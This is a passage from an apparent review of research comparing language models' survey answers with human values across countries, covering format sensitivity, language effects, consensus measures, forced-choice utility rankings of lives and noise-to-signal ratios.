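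Models' agreement with survey respondents also varies within Europe. Wightman and colleagues compared ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with respondents to the European Social Survey. On average, the models agreed most with people in Sweden and least with people in Bulgaria. The gap was 0.090, or a little under half a step on a five-option question. The models generally agreed more with people in Scandinavian and central European countries than with people in Balkan and Baltic ones.

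These studies used different surveys and scoring methods, so their agreement on the broad direction is fairly convincing. However, they differ on which model is best. Sukiennik and colleagues ranked GLM-4 first, although it was one of the smallest models they tested. GPT-5 had the highest average in Liu and colleagues' study, at 0.862, but its successor, GPT-5.5, shared the lowest score in the European study, at 0.581. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score in the European study, at 0.745. It tended to choose the midpoint of the scale, which may have raised its score, so its lead is weak evidence that it represents Europeans better.

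Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *GYROval* that model rankings can be stable within one test. They gave 20 models short scenarios with two defensible choices, each representing one end of an Inglehart-Welzel axis. Changing the role, topic, language or temperature could shift scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the order of the models largely stayed the same. It is therefore safer to say that one model is more secular than another on the same test than to say how secular either model is.

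### Which social groups models match best

Wightman and colleagues also compared people by income, education, religion and other characteristics. The models agreed more with people who were well educated, financially secure, interested in politics and in white-collar jobs. Agreement was 0.039 higher with people who felt most comfortable on their household income than with those who felt least comfortable. Religious denomination made a larger difference, with agreement 0.051 higher for Protestants than for Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. Muslims had the lowest agreement of any group, 0.035 below the overall average.

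The models' answers were closer to those of people living on farms or in the countryside than to those of people in big cities, which doesn't fit the picture of models reflecting the views of wealthy city-dwellers. Agreement was only 0.010 higher for women than for men, and whether it was higher for younger or older people varied by model.

Wightman and colleagues tested whether some countries score higher because more of their people are educated, prosperous or secular. They reweighted each country's respondents so that every country had about the same social mix, and the gaps between countries barely changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0249 to 0.0241. At least for the characteristics they measured, a Swede and a Bulgarian with similar backgrounds would still tend to differ in how closely they agreed with the models.

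How much country matters also depends on what counts as a value. On the full set of questions, country alone explained 7.3% to 27.8% of the variation in people's agreement scores, depending on the model. This was at least as much as all 15 social characteristics combined. On 21 questions about abstract personal values, country explained much less for most models. The national gaps may therefore come largely from opinions on political and social issues, such as climate change and gay rights.

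### Whether the local language helps

Durmus and colleagues found that translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They tested eight languages in ten countries, using the World Values Survey's own translations, and combined each language with three kinds of prompt. Switching from English to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 comparisons. For China, the average score rose from 0.812 to 0.837 with prompts in Chinese, to 0.836 with English prompts telling the models to pretend to be from China, and to 0.859 with both. The exceptions included GPT-5, whose default match with Germany fell slightly in German.

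The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues used newer models and official translations, and asked for percentages, while Durmus and colleagues used machine translations and option probabilities. Because these all changed together, we can't tell from the comparison which one mattered. Sukiennik and colleagues also found mixed results. Using a country's own language usually helped, but English gave the best average when they used one language for all countries.

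Rystrøm and colleagues tested whether models get closer to the values of a language's speakers as they get better at the language. They compared nine models from three families in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. For Google's Gemma models, greater language ability was associated with closer values in all four languages. For the OLMo models, from the research institute AI2, this held only in Danish and Dutch. OpenAI's models showed no clear relationship in those two languages and a negative one in English and Portuguese.

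They also counted the models whose answers were closer to American values than to those of countries where people natively speak the language. An earlier version of the paper, by the same researchers, gave very different counts:

| Prompt language | Earlier version: models leaning American | Published version: models leaning American |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 of 6 | 9 of 9 |
| Danish | 3 of 6 | 1 of 9 |
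| Dutch | 5 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| Portuguese | 0 of 6 | 9 of 9 |

The published version of Rystrøm and colleagues' paper suggests that a language spoken mainly in one country, such as Danish or Dutch, protects a model from American bias because its training text is more culturally uniform. The counts in the earlier version would have suggested nearly the opposite for Dutch and Portuguese. Only the result for English is the same in both versions. Between versions, the researchers added the three OLMo models, replaced the model that classified the answers and revised how they coded the survey questions. The added models can't by themselves account for the reversal in Dutch, so the changes in method probably do.

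Such reversals fit the finding in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that trivial format changes often alter answers by more than real cultures differ.

### Flattening or fragmenting disagreement

In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) studied how well models represent the amount of agreement within a country. They used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology for estimating a group's shared answers when the researcher doesn't know them in advance.

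Imagine an anthropologist asking villagers which plants are good for a fever. If most villagers give similar sets of answers, they probably share a body of beliefs, and the villagers who agree most with everyone else are probably the best guides to it. The method turns this idea into a calculation:

1. Correlate each respondent's answers with every other respondent's to make a table of agreement.
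2. Find the single pattern that accounts for most of the variation in the table (mathematically, its first eigenvector). A respondent's "cultural competence" is how strongly they follow this pattern.
3. Calculate the strength of the consensus, λ₁ / Σλ, where the λs are the table's eigenvalues and λ₁ is the largest. A higher value means that one shared pattern explains more of the variation.
4. Average the answers to each question, giving more weight to respondents with higher competence. The result is the consensus answer.

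"Competence" here means closeness to the dominant view. A dissenter who knows the local culture perfectly well would get a low score.

Pothugunta and Lalor applied the method to World Values Survey answers on 12 topics in ten countries. They gave ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, six prompts for each country, which produced 60 sets of answers to compare with the human ones. The table shows four of the topics. In each cell, the first figure is the average for five countries with low ethnic diversity, such as Japan, and the second is the average for five with high diversity, such as Malaysia.

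| Topic | Questions with the same consensus answer | Models' consensus strength minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% / 80% | +0.12 / +0.23 |
| Religious values | 80% / 100% | +0.18 / +0.17 |
| Science and technology | 48% / 36% | +0.15 / +0.20 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% / 44% | −0.31 / −0.03 |

On corruption and religion, the models usually matched the human consensus but agreed with one another more than people did. On science and technology, they also agreed more than people did, but often on answers that differed from the human consensus. On happiness, the models' answers were fragmented and lacked the fairly clear pattern shared by people in the less diverse countries. Flattening, where the models showed a stronger consensus than people, was more common than fragmentation and occurred in 18 of the 24 averages across all topics and both groups of countries.

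The design probably exaggerates the flattening. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and each model contributed six sets of answers at a temperature of zero, so many of the 60 "respondents" were closely related. Small samples also tend to inflate this measure of consensus. The fragmentation on happiness is more striking because these problems should have pushed the result toward consensus. But it may mean only that different models gave different answers, since the study measured disagreement across models and not within each one.

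### Testing the explanations

The most common explanation for the Western lean is that models learn from text written mostly by people in rich, English-speaking countries. Sukiennik and colleagues found a strong correlation between how well models matched a country and how much web content exists in its main language. But the United States is far above every other country on both measures, so it alone may account for much of the correlation. The match also correlated with national income, so the effect of training text is hard to separate from other differences between rich and poor countries.

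Evidence about individuals gives some support to the idea that models' answers reflect who writes their training text. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models represented the health attitudes of internet users more accurately than those of other people, and did better for countries with high internet access. In Wightman and colleagues' data, the people who spent the most time online and those who spent the least both agreed with the models more than average. The result for those who spent the least is hard to explain by who writes the training text.

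A second explanation is preference tuning, in which developers train a model to give answers that human raters prefer. Tao and colleagues speculate that this may have made GPT-3.5-turbo more secular than GPT-3. But GPT-3 already leaned towards self-expression before OpenAI introduced this training in GPT-3.5-turbo, so preference tuning can't be the only cause. Durmus and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by varying the amount of preference tuning in their model, and were surprised to find that it had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This result comes from one company's model in 2023 and may not hold for current models.

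Developers can also train a model on written principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Pourdavood, in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, points out that particular groups write these principles, so the model may absorb their perspective. Durmus and colleagues studied a model whose principles encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States, but its answers still resembled American ones, so such principles are apparently not enough to prevent a Western lean.

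A developer's nationality explains little about which country's values a model matches. Sukiennik and colleagues found that Chinese models matched the United States better than they matched China, and better than American models did. Liu and colleagues found that China was among the six countries that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched worst. *Faithful or evasive?* cites an evaluation in which Chinese and American models clustered more by their developers' alignment strategies than by nationality. If so, preference tuning matters more than Durmus and colleagues' experiment suggests.

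The choice of questions may also account for part of the pattern. Wightman and colleagues note that most models either refuse questions about gay rights and gender equality or answer in favour of equal rights, which could explain their lower agreement with religious respondents. A survey with fewer such questions might find a smaller gap between Protestants and Muslims with the same models.

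## How the design of a survey changes the result

Even with the same questions, a researcher can change a model's apparent values, for instance by listing the options in a different order. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested how much such choices matter. They argue that survey studies of cultural alignment rely on three assumptions:

- Stability: a model's alignment is a property of the model and stays much the same when the format of the test changes but its meaning doesn't.
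- Extrapolability: a model that matches a culture on a few issues will also match it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a particular culture.

Concluding from the Inglehart-Welzel map that GPT-4o shares Finnish values assumes that the result would hold if the survey's format changed and that it extends beyond the map's ten items. Cultural prompting, which tells a model to answer as a person from a particular culture, depends on whether prompts can steer the model toward that culture's views.

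Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. In most experiments they set the temperature to zero, ran each query three times and averaged the results.

### Reversing the options

To test whether the model's answers were stable, the researchers took 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered. They asked the model how important religion is, for example, with options from "1 = Very important" to "4 = Not at all important", and then asked again with the list reversed. They also varied whether the model had to reply with a number or the full text of an option.

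One study rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1, so one step on a four-point scale is worth 0.33, and compared the averages under each format. All five models' answers changed significantly between formats, and the shift was often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data.

A shift of 0.114 is only about a third of a step, but national averages are close together, so it could easily change which country a model seems to match. A study that used one format and found a model closer to Germany than to Brazil might have found the opposite with the list reversed.

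One likely cause is that models favour certain positions in a list, such as the first. A model may also have learned the usual numbering from published questionnaires, and so give an answer's usual number even after the researcher has reversed the list.

### Rating cover letters

A model might have steadier preferences when nobody asks about its values directly, so Khan and colleagues also built a hiring task. For each of Hofstede's six dimensions, they randomly chose 100 cover letters for technology jobs. GPT-4o rewrote each letter in two contrasting tones, such as individualist and collectivist, which produced 600 pairs. The models then rated the letters, while the researchers varied four features of the task:

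- Comparison: the model stated a preference between two letters or rated each one separately.
- Scale: the ratings had four, five or six points.
- Role: the model played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.
- Reasoning: the model gave only a rating or added two or three sentences of explanation.

The table shows how much each feature changed the models' apparent preferences. The figures for comparison and reasoning are differences between two averages, and those for scale and role are standard deviations across three averages. An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect (p < 0.05).

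| Dimension | Comparison | Scale | Role | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.043 | 0.069* | 0.293* | 0.178 |
| Indulgence | 0.168* | 0.088* | 0.064 | 0.487* |
| Long-term orientation | 0.053 | 0.067* | 0.367* | 0.770* |
| Masculinity | 0.076* | 0.031 | 0.088 | 0.283* |
| Power distance | 0.025 | 0.046* | 0.106 | 0.015 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.102* | 0.043* | 0.338* | 0.298 |

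Asking for reasoning had both the largest effect (0.770, on long-term orientation) and the smallest (0.015, on power distance). The larger effect is more than a third of the scale even if the ratings ran from −1 to 1, the wider of the study's two ranges. Fourteen of the 24 effects were significant.

Some of the changes were also less trivial than Khan and colleagues suggest. Of the three roles, only the hiring manager is described as working for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which might reasonably favour a letter about long-term goals. The scales also differ in that "very likely" is worth 1 on the four- and five-point scales but 0.8 on the six-point scale, where "extremely likely" is the top option.

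The reasoning prompt is also ambiguous. It told the model to explain its reasoning before giving a rating, but the answer template below put the rating first. A model that followed the template would have justified a rating it had already given. The ratings also may not reflect cultural values, since a restrained letter may simply look more professional than an indulgent one.

### Generalising from a few dimensions

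To test extrapolability, the researchers had the models answer Hofstede's questionnaire as people from 65 countries, then calculated each country's scores on six dimensions. They used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group countries with similar scores. They repeated this with every subset of the six dimensions and compared each grouping with the one based on all six. They measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 if two groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

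Groupings based on only a few dimensions matched the grouping based on all the dimensions little better than random groupings would. The similarity index rose above 0.8 when most of the dimensions were included. Some of this rise is automatic, because a grouping based on five dimensions shares most of its data with one based on six.

Hofstede's published scores for real countries gave much the same result. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to judge a model's overall alignment from its individualism score, but it isn't evidence that models are less coherent than people. If a country's individualism is a poor predictor of its other values, the same should be true of a model that represents the country well.

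The design also had each model play only 13 of the 65 countries, so some apparent differences between countries may be differences between models.

### Telling a model which country to represent

To test steerability, Khan and colleagues reused the 180 questions and 15 countries. They told each model to imagine being a person from a given country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answers. They treated each set of answers as a point in space and measured the distances between points. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from people's answers as the answers of people in different countries were from one another.

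The researchers then gave DSPy, a tool that automatically searches for effective prompts, example questions and human answers. The prompt it found lowered the ratio to 1.94. Since both ratios are above 1, the researchers conclude that people in other countries are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to represent it.

However, even at a ratio of 1.94, the models given the better prompt may have been about as close to national opinion as an ordinary citizen is. GlobalOpinionQA contains only national percentages, so each human point presumably represents a country's average answers, and averages lie much closer together than individuals do. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by about 0.16 on a question (0.114 × √2), and the models would be about 0.31 from a country's average. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a population choose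 the four options, as in the earlier example, a typical person is 0.33 from the average.

The ratio of 6.14 has the opposite problem, because it seems too large for poor imitation to explain. On the same assumptions, it would put the models 0.99 away from people on a scale only 1 long, whereas random answers would be only about 0.4 away. Either the 0.114 isn't comparable with these distances, or the test had an error, such as scoring some of the scales backwards. Either way, the figure is weak evidence against steerability, especially since Tao and colleagues found that cultural prompting moved GPT-4o closer to most countries.

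### Offering a neutral option

A model forced to choose between options may express a preference that it would not have expressed if it had been free not to choose. Khan and colleagues studied this by re-examining a widely discussed result from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality.

Mazeika and colleagues showed models two outcomes at a time and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked ten times in each order, then gave each outcome a utility, a number representing how much the model prefers it. The utilities are the ones that best predict the model's choices:

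P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ converts the result into a probability. Two outcomes with equal average utilities each have a 50% chance, and the chance of the one with the higher average approaches 100% as the gap grows.

For lives, the researchers varied both the country and the number of people, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

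U(N) = a·ln(N) + b

The researchers then calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility for GPT-4o as one life from another. Roughly ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The model also ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

The logarithm can turn a modest difference in utility into a large exchange rate. If two countries have the same a, which measures the model's sensitivity to the number of lives, the exchange rate is e^(gap in b / a). With a gap of 1.15, the rate is about ten to one when a = 0.5 and about 100 to one when a = 0.25. An extreme rate may therefore mean that the model responds weakly to the number of lives, not that it strongly favours one country.

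Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between saving one person from one country and one person from another. They asked about every pair of 11 countries in both orders and ran three trials at a temperature of 1. On a four-point scale from "strongly prefer Option A" to "strongly prefer Option B", GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that added "no preference", it chose "no preference" for every pair, so every country scored 0.50.

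### Whether forced choice creates a preference

Khan and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that a model largely constructs its preferences in response to the format. If someone cares equally about two strangers but has to name one, we learn little from their answer about how they value lives. Similarly, a model that always breaks ties in the same direction would produce a clear ranking even if its underlying preference were negligible.

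Ties are common in people too. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an economics experiment that inferred people's preferences from their choices. In one group of participants, 83% had at least one tie between different alternatives, and the average number of ties was more than three. A forced-choice test would have recorded those ties as preferences unless it had another way to detect them.

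The alternative reading is that the neutral option hides a preference. "No preference" is the socially acceptable answer to a question about whose life matters more, and GPT-4o may have learned to give it whenever it is available. A manager can likewise say that nationality makes no difference and still favour applicants from some countries. Mazeika and colleagues similarly note that GPT-4o may deny such a preference if asked directly.

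Some evidence suggests that forced choices reflect more than arbitrary guesses. In the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Mazeika and colleagues report that the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on new pairs, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. The largest models also named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering in their own words. But these tests covered many kinds of outcomes and decisions, such as which painting to save from a fire, so they don't establish that a ranking of nationalities would affect what GPT-4o does.

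A preference for the first option can't explain GPT-4o's ranking on the four-point scale either. Khan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so a model that always chose "somewhat prefer Option A" would have given every country the same score. GPT-4o's answers must have depended on the countries, although perhaps only slightly.

The NeurIPS version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper doesn't cite Khan and colleagues' experiment or test a neutral option, but an appendix discusses how a model can express indifference without one. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked option A regardless of which was listed first. It consistently chose the money when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They interpret always picking A as a sign of indifference, and average the results from the two orders to count it as a 50–50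 preference.

This interpretation is plausible, and it weakens the claim that forced choice necessarily creates preferences. But the experiments differ in a way that makes it hard for either to settle the dispute. Khan and colleagues always weighed one life against one other, so a model that valued everyone equally would have had to break a tie. The same model would face no tie between ten Americans and one Japanese person, and should choose the ten with or without a neutral option. Tie-breaking alone therefore can't explain an exchange rate of ten to one.

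A better test would repeat the comparisons between different numbers of lives but add a neutral option. If GPT-4o then reliably chose to save the larger group, the exchange rates would seem to be a product of the method. If it chose "no preference" between ten Americans and one Japanese person, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't value their lives equally.

The wording of a prompt could affect the result. Mazeika and colleagues' prompt describes the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model prefers. They acknowledge that models may assume different starting points. For example, a model might prefer to learn that doctors had saved a patient in Nigeria because it assumes patients there are less likely to get treatment, not because it values a Nigerian life more.

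### Letting models answer in their own words

Removing the answer options avoids the problem of which ones to offer. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared four ways of asking the ten World Values Survey questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map: with the original options, with the same options reversed, as open questions with an instruction to take a clear stance, and as open questions with an invitation to answer freely. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek-R1.

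For Bangladesh, Germany and the United States, the researchers told the model to answer as a married, well-educated, middle-class man under 50. GPT-4o then matched the open-ended answers to the survey's options. Two of the researchers classified 200 of these answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 95.7% of the time.

Kabir and colleagues conclude that models are more aligned when nobody forces them to choose an option. On their measure that gives partial credit for near misses, an open question gave the best score in 10 of 15 combinations of model and country when they asked in English. However, averaging the published English scores over all 15 combinations gives a less clear picture:

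| Way of asking | Exact matches | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Original options | 43.3% | 66.8% |
| Reversed options | 35.3% | 66.3% |
| Open question, clear stance | 37.3% | 68.9% |
| Open question, free answer | 40.0% | 70.3% |

Free answers scored 3.4 points higher than the original options with partial credit, but 3.3 points lower when only exact matches counted. With just ten questions, each difference equals about a third of a question, so these results only weakly support the claim that open questions reveal closer alignment.

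The evidence that the order of the answer options matters is stronger. For Bangladesh, GPT-4o exactly matched the survey on eight of the ten questions with the options in their original order, but on only four after the researchers reversed the order. The preprint's native-language results are harder to use because the scores for Bangladesh largely repeat the English ones, shifted by one column, probably through a copying error.

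The researchers also gave the models Hofstede's questionnaire and calculated the rank correlation between the models' six dimension scores and the published ones. For the United States, asking open questions that demanded a clear stance raised the average correlation from 0.35 to 0.77, and it rose for every model. For Germany, the average was slightly negative whether the questions had the original options or were in either open form. Only 3 of the 60 English correlations were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce.

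Free answers also can't always be scored. With the least restrictive prompt, 5.25% of replies for Germany and 7% for the United States didn't fit any option, mostly on the importance of God and whether abortion is acceptable. All replies for Bangladesh fit an option. Kabir and colleagues suggest that this reflects differences in the societies' values, but the models may instead treat Bangladeshi opinion on these subjects as uniform, which would be a stereotype.

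### Evidence that models are consistent

Other researchers have found that models' stated values are fairly stable. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, by Moore, Deshpande and Yang, tested models including GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 8,000 questions about more than 300 topics. The models' answers were relatively consistent across paraphrases, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and translations into Chinese, German and Japanese.

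The models were less consistent on controversial subjects such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. Base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants, were about equally consistent on all topics, while fine-tuned models and the study's 165 human participants varied more from topic to topic. This difference between topics may explain part of the conflict with Khan and colleagues' results, since GlobalOpinionQA consists largely of political questions on which people disagree.

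Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether superficial changes to the prompts altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the instructions, changed the option labels and placed the questions after long passages about software. The utilities remained highly correlated across all these changes.

Correlations can stay high despite the shifts that Khan and colleagues found, because moving every answer by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options, which removes much of the position bias that appears when the list is reversed.

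The outcomes in these studies also varied widely, from receiving a ceramic mug to an asteroid devastating Earth. A model can rank such different outcomes consistently but rank similar ones inconsistently, such as saving people from two different countries. These studies are therefore good evidence that models have stable broad priorities, but weaker evidence that the exact distance between a model's answers and those of people in Germany or Brazil is meaningful. Researchers can check a survey's precision by calculating its noise-to-signal ratio, which compares variation from sampling and wording with variation between models.

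### Comparing models with people

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Khan and colleagues chose several of their changes for this reason, citing research showing that people judge options differently side by side than separately, that having to give reasons can alter their judgments, and that the design of a scale influences their ratings. People have real values despite these effects, so similar effects in a model don't prove that it has none.

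The comparison with 0.114 sets one model's answers in different formats against the answers of different countries, so it is not a fair test of whether models are less stable than people. A fairer experiment would give half of a human sample the reversed list and see whether their answers shifted as much as the models' did.

Rystrøm and colleagues provide some evidence that models are less stable than people, since the models they tested were less consistent than repeated samples of human answers. But they compared repeated measurements in general, not responses to a reversed list.

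A value of 0.114 is a more suitable yardstick for deciding whether a survey can show which country a model resembles. Format effects that are similar across countries largely cancel out when researchers compare countries that received the same questionnaire, but not when they compare those countries with a model that reacts differently to the format. A model also has a single set of response tendencies, while a national sample averages over thousands of people, some of whom may favour the first option and others the last.

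The models in these experiments are now old. All five in Khan and colleagues' main tests date from 2024 or early 2025, and the dispute over the value of lives centres on GPT-4o. Newer models may be less sensitive to order, since Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects became rarer as models grew. But scores in the 2026 GYROval study still depended heavily on details such as the role and the language. That study did not repeat the earlier experiments, so it can't show whether reversing a list has the same effect on current models.

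Researchers shouldn't apply the exact effect sizes to newer models, but anyone who tests one in a single format can't rule out a similar problem. Khan and colleagues recommend pre-registering methods, which makes it harder to choose a format after seeing its results.

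## Checking whether a survey score is more than noise

A model's answer to a survey question can vary with random sampling and the wording of the prompt, which are unrelated to culture. Nguyen and Ahmad measured both kinds of noise for the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map and compared them with the differences between models. They ran every test in English, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine smaller models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

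### Calculating the noise-to-signal ratio

The calculation has four steps for each model and question:

1. Ask the question ten times with the same prompt but a different random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. The standard deviation of the answers is σ(seed).
2. Ask it with 30 different prompts, which combine ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being" or "a world citizen", with a neutral, friendly or combative tone. The standard deviation of these answers is σ(prompt).
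3. Calculate every model's average answer to the question. The standard deviation of these averages is σ(culture), the variation between models.
4. Divide the noise by the variation between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ(seed) + σ(prompt)) / σ(culture)

A ratio above 1 means that sampling and rewording move a model's answer by more than models typically differ from one another. Twelve models and ten questions make 120 pairs, but refusals left three of them without a ratio. The ratio was above 1 for 49 (42%) of the other 117 pairs and above 2 for 14.

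The highest ratio, 5.56, was for AceGPT-7B, a model designed for Arabic speakers, on whether abortion is justifiable. It gave a usable answer to only nine of the 30 prompts. Those answers had a standard deviation of about 4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.5 for answers that alternate between 1 and 10.

The table shows each model's average position over the ten prompts with a neutral tone. Higher numbers mean more self-expressive values on the first axis and more secular values on the second.

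| Model | Position on the map | Median ratio | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66, 0.18 | 1.14 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05, −1.72 | 0.00 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28, 0.39 | 0.46 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88, 2.11 | 1.10 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00, −1.16 | 0.99 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66, −1.51 | 0.71 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72, 3.77 | 1.54 | 7 of 10 |
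| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81, 3.96 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38, −0.60 | 0.25 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28, 0.53 | 1.65 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | none | 1.34 | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | none | 0.93 | 4 of 9 |

### How much the verdict depends on the formula

Suppose that a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.4 across seeds and 0.9 across prompts, and that the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.1. Adding the two noise figures and dividing by 1.1 gives (0.4 + 0.9) / 1.1 = 1.18, so the question fails the test. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, their variances add, not their standard deviations. The total noise is then √(0.4² + 0.9²) = 0.98, and the ratio is about 0.90, so the question passes.

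Nguyen and Ahmad mention the root-sum-of-squares but prefer addition because it gives an upper limit on the noise. An upper limit is cautious for certifying that a score is reliable, but not for counting unreliable scores, because it makes the count larger. Applying the root-sum-of-squares to the standard deviations in their appendix reduces the number of pairs above 1 from 49 to 37, which is still nearly a third of all pairs.

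The threshold of 1 is also fairly lenient because, at that noise-to-signal ratio, noise accounts for about half of the variance in single answers. For signal to account for 70%, the ratio would have to be below about 0.65.

However, researchers rarely place a model on the map using single answers. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten prompts. If the errors are independent, averaging ten answers divides the noise by √10, or about 3.2, which would reduce the example's ratio from 1.18 to 0.37. A high ratio is therefore a good reason not to trust one answer to one prompt, but a weaker reason to doubt an average over many prompts.

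### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio divides the noise by the variation between models. Suppose the noise is 0.8, and the standard deviation is 0.5 for the models' averages and 2 for the countries' averages. The ratio is 1.6, yet the survey could still show whether a model is closer to a liberal country or a conservative one. The spread between countries would be a better denominator for a study of which country a model resembles, though it wouldn't necessarily produce lower ratios, since national averages can also be close together.

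A model can also have a low ratio even though its answers are unstable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57 on the question about homosexuality because answers differed widely between models, with a standard deviation of 2.16 on a ten-point scale. But its answers to 25 of the 29 other prompts differed from its answer to the first.

The measurements of seed noise are uneven too. Nguyen and Ahmad recorded none for Claude on any question, because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and they used deterministic settings instead. They acknowledge that this understates Claude's noise, and that the figures for the two OpenAI models may also be too low. The figures for the nine smaller models may be too high, because they measured seed noise at a temperature of 1 but calculated map positions at a temperature of zero. The ratio therefore includes noise that those positions mostly don't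 contain.

The sample also isn't typical of the models most people use. The nine small models account for 40 of the 49 ratios above 1. The three larger models had ratios above 1 on 9 of their 30 questions, and GPT-4o accounted for six of those. GPT-4o-mini did much better than GPT-4o under the same procedure, so a larger model isn't necessarily steadier.

### Which findings survive on the map

When the prompt had a neutral tone, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place, including the Chinese Qwen and Yi models, fell in the self-expressive half of the map. This replicates the broad result Tao and colleagues found with OpenAI's models. It is weaker than finding that the models are close to Western countries, because their positions on the self-expression axis range from 0.88 to 6.05.

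Some of the more extreme positions probably come from comparing single answers with national averages. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 whenever they gave a usable answer, but a country can average 10 only if every respondent answers 10. On this question, these models therefore score further towards self-expression than any country.

Exact positions on the map are much less reliable than the general direction. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 units, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. Even the "combative" prompts were mild, with instructions such as "Answer the following survey question plainly and directly." As a rough comparison, Finland and Jordan are about four units apart on Tao and colleagues' map, though the two maps are not strictly interchangeable.

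Averaging over ten prompts doesn't remove this kind of error if all ten have the same tone, so the tone result is stronger evidence of imprecision than the ratios are. Mistral-7B is an extreme case, though. It gave usable answers to only 18 of the 30 prompts on God and on abortion, so some of the shift in its scores may reflect which prompts it answered.

Refusals kept two models off the map. One, AceGPT-7B, would have been a useful test of whether training on Arabic text moves a model towards Arab values. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced its missing answer on national pride with the midpoint of the scale, its nearest neighbours were in East Asia and Eastern Europe. They don't treat this position as valid, and the model's erratic answers to other questions are another reason to doubt it. At a temperature of 1, AceGPT did answer the national pride question in half of its ten runs, so whether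 a model refuses can depend on the settings.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make its results noisier. The researchers first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT refused the survey's own wording. The reworded question was the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they went back to asking how important God is, the median fell to 0.95.

### Reasoning first and asking many times

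Libovický tested two other choices that researchers make, the answer format and the decoding method, using 143 World Values Survey questions and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models either gave only a number or justified their answer step by step before giving one. For each format, he compared the single answer from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, with the average of many randomly sampled answers.

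The table gives the mean squared difference between the models and Americans when the questions were in English. To calculate it, Libovický put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, squared the difference between the model's answer and the population's average, and averaged the results over all questions. For comparison, the figure is 0.009 between Americans and Britons and 0.046 between Americans and Iranians.

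| Model | Number only, greedy | Number only, sampled | Reasoning first, greedy | Reasoning first, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral | 0.094 | 0.041 | 0.188 | 0.022 |
| EuroLLM | 0.165 | 0.059 | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.082 | 0.074 | 0.199 | 0.062 |

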